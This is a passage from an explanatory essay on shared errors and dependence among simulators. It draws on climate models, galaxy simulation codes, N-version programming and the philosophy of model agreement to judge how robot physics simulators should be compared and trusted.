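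Conversely, similar outputs can have different causes. One engine may calculate that a pushed object slides 30 centimetres using the correct friction, while another gets the same distance because too much friction offsets too hard a push. The two will give different distances on a different floor. Abramowitz and colleagues note that such coincidences become less likely as the comparison covers more variables.

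When real measurements are available, correlating simulators' errors is a better way to measure dependence than comparing their outputs. Two accurate engines with unrelated errors will have an error correlation near zero, even if their outputs are very close. But the correlation reflects the combined effect of everything in the simulator, and any flaw in the measurements affects it too.

Merrifield and colleagues suggest a way to judge dependence without using errors. An earlier version of their method measured accuracy and similarity with the same variables, which raised the concern that it would penalise models for converging on reality. They now use separate variables for each. For similarity, they choose long-term, large-scale patterns that differ strongly between models and vary little by chance, then check the resulting families against what is known about the models' origins. They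 did not test robot engines, but a developer might extend their idea by judging similarity from how far two blocks interpenetrate on contact or how energy drifts in a frictionless swing. These depend on the solver and have little to do with how well the engine predicts a real push.

### Tuning to the same data

Simulators that share no code can also become alike when their developers tune them to the same measurements. Sanderson and colleagues list both common tuning practices and common parameterisations as sources of dependence among climate models. If the measurements contain an error, every simulator tuned to them may reproduce it.

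Tuning complicates both of the other methods, tracing models' ancestry and comparing their output. A family tree doesn't record tuning, so two models with separate ancestries may still have been tuned to the same data set. Tuning can also make models' output look more dependent than the models are. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that two models may simulate today's climate similarly because their developers compared them with the same observations, yet have very different climate sensitivities. Similarity in the tuned quantity therefore implies little about the quantity of interest. They also warn that a poor formula can appear accurate if it compensates for errors elsewhere in the model. Two teams tuning to the same data set may compensate for errors in different ways, so that their models agree only in the conditions the data cover.

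Abramowitz and colleagues describe dependence as a property of a specific quantity in one simulation, relative to the rest of the ensemble, and conclude that it is not a general property of a simulator. For example, two engines can be independent for walking but nearly identical for grasping.

### Galaxy codes and physics engines

Whether two CAMELS codes count as related can depend on the measure used. By ancestry, SIMBA and ASTRID are the related pair. Nagamine and colleagues explain that the programs behind both descend from an older program, GADGET-3, while IllustrisTNG runs on AREPO.

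The simulators' output suggests a different pairing, of IllustrisTNG with ASTRID. Nagamine and colleagues cite a comparison of how much ordinary matter ends up more than about three million light years from the dark matter it started beside. The share is around 10% in both IllustrisTNG and ASTRID, and around 40% in SIMBA. Ni and colleagues' network suggests a third pairing, because it was trained on IllustrisTNG and transferred fully to SIMBA but not to ASTRID. Each pair of codes is therefore the closest by one of the three measures. Transfer is the most relevant measure for a developer of such networks, but it can be tested only after training one, and another network might rely on different features.

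All three codes also set the strength of galactic winds from the properties of whole galaxies or their surroundings, and their developers tuned feedback to similar observations of nearby galaxies. Nagamine and colleagues conclude that feedback may vary less than the variety of gas solvers would suggest. CROCODILE departs from this pattern, but it isn't fully independent either, because it runs on GADGET-4, the direct successor to GADGET-3. The inherited gravity calculation is probably harmless, because it is the kind of well-established physics that Abramowitz and colleagues would exempt.

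The same questions arise for robot engines, though applying the climate methods to them is an inference. The simulators Lei and colleagues used still differed in their contact solvers, among other ways, so two engines that share a solver lack an important source of difference. If the errors of four engines had a correlation of 0.1, except for one pair that shared a solver and had a correlation of 0.9, the average correlation would be 0.23. The four would then count as 2.4 independent engines, instead of the 3.1 they would count as if every pair had a correlation of 0.1.

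If two engines share a solver, the developer should hold out both at once in a held-out simulator test. The poor transfer between NVIDIA's IsaacGym and IsaacSim suggests that a shared brand name is not a reliable sign of such a relationship. But poor transfer doesn't show that two engines have no errors in common, because any bias they share cancels out when they are compared.

### Separately written programs that failed together

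Simulators can share errors even without shared code or shared tuning, so a developer cannot fully solve the problem by commissioning several teams to write simulators from scratch. Software engineers proposed the same approach, called N-version programming, for safety-critical programs in the 1970s. Separate teams write programs to one specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

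*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

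Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests, a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and by their preliminary count about half involved two or more programs. Every shared fault they examined appeared at more than one university. Some programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when the computer rounds. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make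 mistakes in the same places. Another possibility is that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

Programs that shared a misconception did not always fail on the same tests. Comparing cosines made four programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests. The straight-line fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The rest of each program determined when the mistake caused a failure. By analogy, two simulators that omit the same effect may still disagree in many situations, so a developer who sees them disagree should not assume that their errors are unrelated.

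Knight and Leveson acknowledge their experiment's limits. It covered one problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer still contained several faults found in other programs. The method also couldn't detect a fault common to all 27 programs and the reference, because they would all have given the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

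Some systems of the time acted on disagreement between programs instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap control on the Airbus A310, where two programs ran on separate processors and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for long enough. Backup procedures then allowed a safe landing. This is close to treating disagreement among simulators as a warning sign, and it has the same weakness, because the system does not disconnect if both programs make the same mistake.

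It is hard to prove that two very reliable programs fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 tests, independent programs would fail together once in ten billion, and confirming that rate would take far more than ten billion tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for programs that must be extremely reliable. Simulators are easier to check in one respect, because their errors are frequent and vary in size. A few hundred real pushes of a box could give a usable estimate of the correlation between two simulators' errors, at least for pushing boxes.

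Language models have reduced the work of writing many versions of a program from one specification, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun using them for this. A developer could obtain five new physics engines or five mock shops in this way. Knight and Leveson's students had different teachers, but five simulators written by one language model may share its misconceptions about friction or about how customers complain, as well as any mistake in the specification.

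## When climate models err together, and networks trained on them

Observations can reveal an error that simulators share, and the most prominent current example in climate science involves the tropical Pacific. Its surface is warm in the west and cooler in the east, where cold water rises along the equator, and this contrast affects winds and rainfall around the world. Since 1979 the west has warmed quickly while part of the east has cooled slightly, so the contrast has grown. Part of the Southern Ocean, which surrounds Antarctica, has also cooled. In most climate model runs of the same period, both of the areas that cooled instead warm, and the Pacific contrast shrinks.

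The mismatch also affects the models' results far from the Pacific. In *Climate impacts of tropical Pacific SST trends in boreal winter*, Thomas, Kang and colleagues (2026) constrained models to follow the observed trends in Pacific sea surface temperature (SST). The models' temperature and rainfall trends then became more realistic in South Asia, southern Africa and the Americas. Several errors that look unrelated can therefore have the same cause.

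### How often model runs match the observed trend

There is only one real climate history, and natural fluctuations might have cooled the eastern Pacific for a few decades by chance. To allow for this, researchers compare the observations with individual runs from large ensembles rather than with the ensemble average, because averaging cancels most of the fluctuations.

Wills (2022) compared the observed trends for 1979–2020 with large ensembles from 16 models. No run matched the full size of both the strengthening Pacific contrast and the Southern Ocean cooling in the main observational dataset. The mismatch was particularly large in the western Pacific and the eastern Indian Ocean. Scientists think natural fluctuations contribute little to trends over several decades there, so the mismatch points to an error in how the models respond to greenhouse gases and other external influences.

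Seager, Henderson and Cane (2022), in *Persistent Discrepancies between Observed and Modeled Trends in the Tropical Pacific*, used a longer period and 511 model runs. They measured the contrast between west and east. They also measured the contrast between the equator and the water just north and south of it, because the observed lack of warming is confined to a narrow band where cold water rises. They used five observational datasets, which differ partly because their makers filled gaps in the early measurements differently. No run matched the changes in two of the datasets, and only a handful matched the other three.

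Later studies reached similar results with other periods and measures. The table includes counts from *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), a review of how well models reproduce past trends, and *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy* (Kang, Putrasahan and colleagues, 2026). Many model runs appear in more than one study, so the rows are not independent.

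| Study | Runs | Period | Observed change | Runs that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seager and colleagues | 511 | 1958–2018 | Both contrasts, in two datasets | None |
| Seager and colleagues | 511 | 1958–2018 | Both contrasts, in three other datasets | A handful |
| Simpson and colleagues | 495 | 1979–2023 | West–east contrast, average of 200 estimates | 1 |
| Simpson and colleagues | 495 | 1979–2023 | West–east contrast, lowest of 200 estimates | 20 |
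| Kang and colleagues | 714 | 1979–2014 | Cooling of both the south-eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, in two datasets | Fewer than 10 |

If the observed trend were one more draw from the same distribution as the 495 runs, there would be a 2 in 496 (0.4%) chance that at most one run would equal or exceed it. That calculation overstates the evidence, because scientists chose to study this trend after noticing it was odd. Simpson and colleagues warn that anyone who checks enough variables, regions and periods will find some discrepancies by chance, and that discrepancies are probably easier to publish than successes.

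Byrne, Seager and Smerdon (2026), in *CMIP6 models cannot capture long-term forced changes in the tropical Pacific*, avoided having to choose a period by examining every period of 20 years or more between 1870 and 2024. They compared five observational datasets with 337 runs from 14 models. The models failed to match many observed long-term trends, especially those that ended recently.

They also found that the models that do match these trends succeed for the wrong reason. Greenhouse gases and other external influences weaken the contrast in these models, but the models' natural fluctuations are so large that they sometimes reverse the effect. If a model's forced trend is *μ* and chance gives its trends a standard deviation of *σ*, the share of its runs that reach the observed trend *t* is

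$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. Suppose the observed contrast grew by 0.4°C, while the forced change in two models is a fall of 0.2°C. If chance varies the trend by 0.2°C in one model and 0.4°C in the other, about one run in 740 matches in the quieter model and one in 15 in the noisier one. The forced response is equally wrong in both. A developer who ranks robot simulators by how often they reproduce a real result could make the same mistake and prefer the simulator with the most exaggerated randomness.

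### Successes, failures and five explanations

The models' overall record is much better than their record in the Pacific. Simpson and colleagues list ten trends for which most models get both the direction and the size right, including the increases in global temperature, total water vapour and the likelihood of marine heatwaves. For seven others, the direction is right but the size is doubtful or wrong. For example, the difference in rainfall between wet and dry tropical regions has grown more than in most model runs.

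Climate models also fail clearly outside the Pacific. *Climate models fail to capture strengthening wintertime North Atlantic jet and impacts on Europe* compares the observed strengthening of the winter winds high over the North Atlantic between 1951 and 2020 with 303 model runs. The observed trend is larger than the trend in any run, and only four runs show more than half of it. Models also make the air near the ground moister in dry regions, where observations show no increase on average.

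Simpson and colleagues give five possible reasons for a mismatch between observed and simulated trends:

1. The models respond wrongly to external influences such as greenhouse gases.
2. The models' natural fluctuations are unrealistic, for example too small.
3. The historical inputs given to the models are wrong.
4. The observations contain errors, or their uncertainty is larger than reported.
5. The method of comparison is faulty.

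One study reported that the coldest temperature of each year was falling across the northern mid-latitudes, although climate models showed it rising. Later work found that the number of weather stations had declined in the warmer, southern part of the region, which lowered the average. After correcting for this, researchers found slight warming in the observations, well within the models' range.

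Wrong inputs may explain another apparent failure. CMIP5 models did not reproduce the weakening of the northern summer storm tracks. CMIP6 models did better, possibly because they used different estimates of aerosols, the small particles that pollution adds to the air. But researchers have shown this effect of the aerosol estimates in only one model.

A model's match with observations also needs checking. CMIP5 models could reproduce the observed loss of Arctic sea ice, but only in runs that warmed the whole planet too much. The excess warming compensated for simulated ice that responded too weakly to warming.

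The Pacific mismatch persists across several observational datasets, several ways of measuring it and many choices of period, so faulty observations or a faulty comparison are less likely to explain it. It is harder to tell whether the models' forced response or their natural fluctuations are wrong. Missing inputs could also contribute, because conventional models leave out the fresh water from melting Antarctic ice, which may help to cool the Southern Ocean.

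The same list would be useful in robotics, though this is an inference from the climate review. If a real box slides further than every simulator predicts, the simulators may share an error in their contact physics, the developer may have entered the wrong weight for the box in all of them, or the camera measuring the slide may be badly calibrated.

### A simulation with a much finer grid

If the models do share an error, one possible cause is their coarse grid. Kang and colleagues ran a climate model called ICON on a finer grid, with cells about 5 kilometres across in the ocean and 10 in the atmosphere. In its simulation of 1979–2014, the south-eastern tropical Pacific and the Pacific part of the Southern Ocean both cooled, much as observed. Global temperature rose by 0.56°C in the simulation, which was also close to the observed rise, whereas conventional models tend to warm too much.

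Part of their explanation concerns eddies, swirling currents a few tens of kilometres wide that conventional models are too coarse to represent directly. A strong current circles Antarctica from west to east, and eddies normally carry heat across it towards the pole. In the ICON simulation, winds over the Pacific part of this current strengthened, the eddies carried less heat across it, and the current moved north. The current also carried the extra heat from the atmosphere away to other oceans. The water south of the current could therefore cool even though the air above was heating it more than before.

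Winds and clouds then carried the cooling to the tropics. The prevailing winds off South America, which blow north-west towards the equator, strengthened over the cooler water and increased evaporation, cooling the surface further. Off Chile and Peru, cooler water also favours sheets of low cloud, which reflect sunlight and cool the water more. This cloud feedback is too weak in most conventional models. In ICON it was 33% weaker than observed, but stronger than in most other models.

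The finer grid also seems to help with the clouds. When Kang and colleagues averaged ICON's output over cells two degrees wide, the feedback appeared 39% weaker, which suggests that coarse averages hide strong local effects. The finer grid also represents the Andes better. The mountains shield the cool coastal water from winds that blow across the Amazon, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle*.

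However, Kang and colleagues ran the historical simulation only once, so the match could be luck. To estimate how likely that is, they ran ICON for 110 years with conditions fixed at their 1950 values and calculated the trends in randomly chosen 36-year segments. The historical run's cooling lay just inside the region containing 95% of those trends. Kang and colleagues conclude that natural fluctuations alone are unlikely to explain the cooling, but this result doesn't rule them out. The estimate is also rough, because 110 years contain only three non-overlapping 36-year periods. More historical runs from different starting states would test this better.

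It is also uncertain which feature of ICON matters. The team both shrank the grid cells and switched off the formulas that usually stand in for ocean eddies and tall storm clouds. Seven other models with finer grids did not consistently reproduce the observed pattern, though some of their grids may still have been too coarse for Southern Ocean eddies. ICON also has faults, including an equatorial Pacific that is too cold, which may explain why its cooling extends too far west.

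*Emergent climate projection discrepancies stem from spurious rainband* instead traces the problem to a band of rain south of the equator that many models produce where observations show dry conditions all year. Models without this band produce forced warming patterns closer to the observed one. This explanation and the one based on eddies may both be partly right, since errors in the tropics and the Southern Ocean can reinforce each other.

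A climate model with a fine grid can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. *Assessing Earth's Energy Imbalance Trend in the Early 21st Century* (2026) describes a model run that matched the observed trend in the difference between the energy the Earth receives and loses. The match came from large openings in the simulated Antarctic sea ice that do not appear in observations.

If Kang and colleagues are right about eddies, conventional models share the error because limited computing power keeps them all coarse. Adding another coarse model, even one written from scratch, would not have exposed the error.

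### Training networks to separate forced change from chance

A neural network trained on climate models can learn their shared errors, and a large comparison of statistical methods has tested how far this happens. The methods had to estimate the forced response from a single climate history. In a climate model, that estimate can be checked against the average of many runs, but the real world has only one record.

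*Forced Component Estimation Statistical Method Intercomparison Project (ForceSMIP)* (Wills, Deser and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 methods, including three simple reference methods. Participants could train their methods on 185 runs from five climate models. The runs covered 1850 to 2100, for a total of more than 46,000 simulated years, compared with 73 years of observations in the test.

The organisers then gave participants ten unlabelled records for 1950–2022. Four were single runs from the training models, five came from models not used in training, and one contained the observations. Only two organisers knew which was which. Participants had to estimate the forced response in eight variables, including sea surface temperature, rainfall and air pressure.

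The methods fall into two broad groups. Simple methods mostly use the record itself. For example, low-frequency component analysis finds the slowest-changing patterns in a record and treats them as forced, because most natural fluctuations are faster. Pattern-based methods, which include four neural networks, learn from the training models what forced change usually looks like.

For a method's estimate *f̂* and the true forced trend *f*, both maps of the whole globe, the main score was the relative error

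$$E = \frac{\lVert \hat f - f \rVert}{\lVert f \rVert}$$

where the double bars denote the overall size of a map. This score can reward a method for giving no answer. An estimate of zero everywhere always has an error of 1. If chance has contributed twice as much to a rainfall trend as external influences have, the unprocessed record has an error of about 2, so answering zero halves the error. Some machine learning methods did almost this for rainfall and air pressure. The organisers therefore also measured how well the estimated pattern correlated with the true one, which does not depend on its size.

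On the five models not used in training, most methods improved on the unprocessed record. Pattern-based methods generally had smaller errors than simple ones, although they often did worse on the pattern of rainfall. Results were not systematically different on the models used in training, so the methods had transferred well by the usual standard of a held-out simulator test.

### What happened on the observations

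Methods with similar scores produced very different results when applied to the real record. One version of low-frequency component analysis attributed almost all of the observed sea surface temperature trend from 1980 to 2022 to external influences, including the cooling in the eastern Pacific. A pattern-based method called EOF-SLR produced a forced trend much closer to the average of the training models, and so attributed most of the difference between that average and the observed trend to chance. A neural network, UNet3D-LOCEAN, produced a result between the two.

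EOF-SLR and the neural network had scored slightly better on the unfamiliar models, but Wills and colleagues say they cannot tell which estimate is closest to the truth. Even the direction of the forced change in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific was uncertain. The middle two-thirds of the estimates from successful methods ranged from a cooling of 0.27°C to a warming of 0.10°C between 1950 and 2022, relative to the ocean average.

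The models' shared pattern therefore carried over only partly to the estimates. Averaged across the successful methods, the estimated forced trend in the eastern Pacific was close to zero, between the observed cooling and the warming in the training models. The observations came from only one set of products, so an error in them would affect every estimate.

A later analysis by Jnglin Wills, Deser and colleagues (2026), *Attribution of Pacific trend discrepancies*, examined how the choice of method affects the explanation for the mismatch between modelled and observed Pacific trends. The methods whose estimates varied least showed biases learned from the training models. Under these methods, the mismatch appeared to be mostly due to chance, while under methods with less of this bias it appeared to be mostly due to an error in the models' forced response. A network that has learned from the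 models that forced change warms the eastern Pacific can therefore mask their error by classifying observed cooling as a chance fluctuation.

Jnglin Wills and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the methods that rely less on climate models, which would mean that the models' forced response is wrong. This seems reasonable but isn't conclusive, because a method that treats slow change as forced will also misread a natural fluctuation that lasts 40 years as forced. Tests on climate models would expose this weakness only if the models' own slow fluctuations are realistic, which is also in dispute.

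The held-out test could not distinguish between the methods because the held-out models share the bias that a network learns from the training models. A shared bias cancels when simulators are compared with each other, so no score on the held-out models can reveal it, however many the developer holds out. The same limit applies to the cosmology networks that worked on a second simulation code.

### Tuning on observations

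Real data can remove part of a shared bias, as El Niño forecasting shows. El Niño is a natural warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that returns every few years. The observed record contains only a few dozen events, too few to train a large neural network from scratch. Researchers can instead train the network on thousands of simulated years from climate models, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on observations.

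A simplified calculation shows why the correction is likely to be partial. Suppose the network has to learn one number, such as how strongly warm water below the surface affects the temperature several months later. Training on the models gives it a starting value with a shared bias *b*, and the models' values have a standard deviation of *σ*. If fine-tuning gives this starting value and *n* real events the weights that their apparent uncertainties justify, the bias that remains is

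$$b \times \frac{\nu^2/n}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2/n}$$

where *ν* is the noise in the evidence from each event. With a true value of 1, a shared bias of 0.3, a noise of 1 and 30 events, a spread of 0.1 among the models leaves a bias of 0.23. A spread of 0.3 leaves only 0.08. The more closely the models agree, the more of their shared error survives. Fine-tuning a real network follows this formula only loosely, because the result also depends on how long the training continues and which parts of the network it changes.

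Researchers can check an El Niño forecast within a year or two. They can also leave recent decades out of the fine-tuning and test the network on them, which gives direct evidence of whether the correction worked. They can hardly do this for the forced trend in the Pacific, because the observations contain only one such trend and the test would need others. A robot developer can usually run such a test by fine-tuning on a few dozen real pushes and testing on a few dozen more, though the correction may not extend to floors or objects missing from those trials.

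The test has to use real data, because a successful correction can increase the error on a held-out simulator. Suppose again that a box slides 10 centimetres on a real floor, while three simulators predict 12, 13 and 14. A network trained on the first and last learns to predict 13, so its error is zero on the held-out simulator and 3 centimetres on the real floor. If fine-tuning then corrects its prediction to 10, its error falls to zero on the real floor but rises to 3 centimetres on the held-out simulator. A developer who used the held-out simulator to choose between the two versions would keep the uncorrected one.

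## When agreement justifies confidence

Climate scientists often treat agreement among models as a reason for confidence, even though many models can share a bias and be wrong together. Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 relying on such agreement. Philosophers of science dispute whether the practice is justified. Their arguments mostly concern climate models, so it is an inference that they also apply to robot simulators.

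Suppose four simulators agree that a walking robot will not slip on a particular tiled floor. Simulators agree on a claim if each one's result implies it, even if their results differ in other ways. The value of this agreement may depend on whether the simulators share a contact solver, the code that calculates the forces between foot and floor. It may also depend on whether the claim is "the robot will not slip" or "the robot slips less than 5% of the time".

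### Parker's three targets

Wendy Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, considers predictions that scientists don't already regard as very likely or very unlikely. Agreement among models might support three conclusions about such a prediction:

1. The prediction is probably true.
2. Scientists should be significantly more confident in it.
3. Their claim to have evidence for it is more secure.

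Parker finds that none of these follows for today's climate models, at least by the arguments the paper examines.

To conclude that an agreed prediction is probably true, scientists need a reason to think that at least one model is right about it, because if one is right and all agree, all are right. The ensemble could cover the plausible ways of modelling the system so thoroughly that it almost certainly includes an adequate model, or it could have a good record on similar questions. Neither reason applies to climate ensembles, because they weren't designed to cover the plausible ways of modelling the climate and nobody has checked a prediction made a century ahead. Their success in reproducing past observations is weaker evidence because modellers tuned the models to some of those observations.

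A robot developer could compile a record of the simulators' past predictions, but it has to show how often they were right when they agreed. Suppose at least one of the four simulators was right about 95 of 100 earlier floors, and all four agreed about 50. If the question is yes-or-no, simulators that are all wrong must give the same answer, so the five floors they all got wrong are among those 50. The agreed prediction was therefore right for 45 of the 50 floors, or 90%, which is lower than the 95% of all floors where at least one simulator was right.

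Whether confidence should rise depends on how much more likely the agreement is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{no slip} \mid \text{agreement})}{P(\text{slip} \mid \text{agreement})} = \frac{P(\text{no slip})}{P(\text{slip})} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{no slip})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{slip})}$$

A significant rise requires the last fraction, the likelihood ratio, to be well above 1. Suppose each simulator predicts "no slip" in 70% of the cases where the real robot keeps its footing and in 30% of the cases where it slips. If the developer starts with even odds, the effect of the agreement depends on how the simulators' errors are related:

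| Relation between the errors | Chance of agreement on "no slip" if the robot will not slip | Chance of the same agreement if it will slip | Probability of no slip after the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 24% | 0.8% | 97% |
| All four results always identical | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| False alarms independent, missed slips shared | 24% | 30% | 44% |

The second row is an extreme case of a shared solver. The solver decides every result, so four simulators provide no more evidence than one. In the third row, agreement is evidence against the claim, although each simulator is right more often than not. This could happen even with four different solvers if false alarms have a different cause in each simulator, while missed slips have a single cause, such as a thin film of water that none of the simulators represents.

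Climate models leave out some of the same processes and simplify others in similar ways, and their errors are correlated. Parker concludes that scientists can't show that agreement is much more likely when a prediction is true than when it is false.

A claim to have evidence is more secure if it would survive the failure of one of its assumptions, even if the evidence is no stronger. If the solver in one simulator is faulty, a second simulator with a different solver may still provide evidence that the robot will not slip. If all four share the solver, a single fault undermines them all. Agreement therefore adds security only if each result counts as evidence and the results rest on assumptions that can fail separately. Parker argues that, for climate models, it is largely unknown whether an individual model's result counts as evidence about the details of long-term change.

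None of this casts doubt on the expectation that the world will keep warming, which also rests on basic physics, observations and simpler models. Parker's conclusion is about agreement on its own, and leaves open whether scientists could justify more confidence by examining what the models have in common.

### Lloyd's causal core

Lloyd takes up that possibility. Models of one type share a causal core, meaning a representation of the cause of interest, but differ in their other assumptions. For models of recent warming, the core is the set of equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit heat. Lloyd argues that agreement can help confirm the core under these conditions:

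- The models combine the core with a variety of other assumptions and still produce the same result.
- Observations confirm that result.
- Experiments or observations support the core independently.
- Each of the varied assumptions has some evidence of its own, even if nobody knows which is best.

The variety matters because a match with observations might otherwise come from one particular cloud formula. If models with different cloud formulas all match, the core they share is a better explanation. In Lloyd's example, 58 runs from 14 models that included greenhouse gases reproduced the 20th century's warming of about 0.8°C. Another 19 runs, from five models with only natural causes such as volcanic eruptions, were routinely cooler and did not follow the observations. Laboratory experiments in the 19th century had already linked carbon dioxide to warming.

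*Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (Lloyd, 2010) responds to the objection that modellers may have tuned the models to match the temperature record. It cites changes in the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere. Modellers had not used these changes to build their models, yet simulations that included greenhouse gases matched them well, while simulations with natural causes alone did not. Direct measurements also support individual parts of the models. For example, ground and satellite instruments have confirmed that the models' estimates of water vapour are in the right range.

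For the robot, the core might be the rule that a foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds a certain fraction of the force pressing it down. Suppose engineers have measured that fraction for the robot's soles on tiles and tested the motors on a bench, and the simulators reproduce recorded walks. If the four simulators use different solvers, their agreement is evidence that the rule explains why the robot keeps its footing. If they share a solver, the solver is in effect part of the core. This is fine if separate tests show that the solver works, but the simulators' agreement can't replace those tests.

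Lloyd's argument gives weaker support to the claim "slips less than 5% of the time". Lloyd points out that a model can explain something well but predict it poorly. Exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles, but it poorly predicts who will fall ill, because most exposed people don't. Similarly, the friction rule may explain why slips are rare without determining how rare they are, which also depends on the motors, the sensors and the condition of the floor.

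Lloyd and Parker are therefore largely compatible. Parker asks whether agreement supports a prediction, while Lloyd asks whether agreement and other evidence support the causal core that the models share. Lloyd holds that confidence in this core also gives some support to predictions made with it, but the support doesn't extend equally to everything the models produce. For example, models with the same well-tested greenhouse core mostly get the recent trend in the tropical Pacific wrong.

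### Dethier's rival hypotheses

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier shares Parker's view that agreement among models rarely settles the questions climate scientists are working on, but attributes this more to the questions than to the models. Dethier argues that agreement is informative when the rival hypotheses exclude each other but unreliable when they overlap.

"The robot will slip" and "the robot will not slip" exclude each other. For such a pair, *h*₁ and *h*₂, Dethier splits the likelihood ratio into two parts:

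$$\frac{P(E \mid h_1)}{P(E \mid h_2)} = \frac{S_1}{S_2} \times \prod_i \frac{P(e_i \mid h_1)}{P(e_i \mid h_2)}$$

Here *eᵢ* is the result of model *i* and *E* is all the results. The product is the evidence the results would provide if they were independent. *S*₁ is the probability of *E* if *h*₁ is true, divided by what that probability would be if the results were independent, and *S*₂ is the same for *h*₂. Agreement favours *h*₁ if each model is more likely to give its result when *h*₁ is true than when *h*₂ is true, and dependence between the results does not cancel their combined evidence for *h*₁.

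Both conditions can hold even when the models are poor and related. In Dethier's example, each of ten models is only 1.5 times as likely to support a hypothesis if it is true as if it is false, and the clustering of their results is five times as likely if the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio is still 1.5¹⁰/5, or about 12, which would raise a 50% probability to over 90%.

Dethier calls these assumptions, if anything, pessimistic, but stronger dependence would change the result. If the ten models were identical, the divisor would be 1.5⁹, or about 38, and the ratio would fall to 1.5, the same as for a single model. In the table above, independent results would give a ratio of about 30, but because the simulators miss some of the same slips, that ratio is divided by 37, and the second condition fails.

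Dethier replies that scientists would probably have noticed such cases. If models agreed more readily on falsehoods than on truths, scientists should have found this when comparing them with observations. Instead, climate models' errors tend to be larger where the models disagree more. Without specific evidence of a problem, a reasonable person may therefore treat agreement as evidence. This reply is weaker for robots on unfamiliar floors, because a developer who had tested the simulators only on dry tiles would not have noticed if they all failed to represent water.

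The claim "slips less than 5% of the time" overlaps with other claims that the same results support. If the simulators give slip rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 3%, they agree on "less than 5%", but also on "less than 4%" and "less than 10%". Evidence cannot favour each of these ranges over the others, so agreement alone gives no reason to choose 5%. Dethier makes the same point about climate sensitivity, where model estimates that all fall between 1.5 and 4.5°C also all fall between 1 and 5°C.

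The overlap comes from the question, not from how the claim is worded. If 5% is a safety limit and the developer asks only whether the real rate is below it, the two answers cannot both be true, so agreement can be informative again.

Known error limits can also solve the problem. If tests had shown that each simulator's rate was within two percentage points of the real one, the real rate would have to be between 1% and 2.5% to be within two points of all four estimates. This holds even if the simulators share a solver, because the limit already includes any shared bias. Dethier argues that climate scientists lack error limits narrow enough to be useful, and should use statistical methods based on where the results fall, not only on whether they agree. Such methods still have to allow for dependence among the models.

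### Schupbach's live explanations

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* offers a way to decide which simulator to add next. Schupbach objects to the many accounts of agreement that require sources to be statistically independent, because scientists often learn a lot from experiments that are almost the same. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He then saw other kinds of pollen move too, which ruled out the peculiar shape of the first kind as the cause. Powdered minerals also moved, which ruled out any vital force in living matter. Each experiment changed very little, but the particles could have stayed still if a rival explanation had been true.

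On Schupbach's account, a new result supports the favoured hypothesis if that hypothesis and a rival that hasn't been ruled out both explain the earlier agreement, but the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts that the new method will agree too and the rival strongly predicts that it won't. If the new method agrees, the result practically eliminates the rival. The benefit is greater if the rival was initially plausible and fitted the earlier results well.

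Suppose three simulators with the same solver predict that the robot will not slip. The developer assigns a 50% probability to the prediction being correct, 30% to a fault in the solver, and 20% to some other error, such as the missing film of water. A fourth simulator with the same solver would agree in all three cases, so its agreement leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a simulator with a different solver agrees instead, that rules out the solver fault, and the probability that the prediction is correct rises to 0.5/0.7, or 71%. Agreement from further solvers would not raise it any higher, because changing the solver would not reveal the other errors.

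The same reasoning applies to the claim "slips less than 5% of the time", but agreement supports it only if the new simulator could realistically have produced a slip rate of 5% or more. If changing the solver could raise the rate from 1% to at most 3%, the simulators were certain to agree on "less than 5%", so their agreement is no evidence for the claim.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that the account fails for many ensembles of models. The fact that a real robot will not slip cannot by itself explain what a program calculates. The explanation must also include that the simulators are adequate for the question, and not by luck. But two solvers may rest on incompatible assumptions about contact. A developer who thinks that at most one of them can be adequate cannot explain their agreement by saying that both are. If the developer instead thinks that the difference doesn't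 matter, both solvers will give the same result anyway, and the second cannot rule anything out. Harris adds that being unsure which case applies doesn't help, because the account fails in both.

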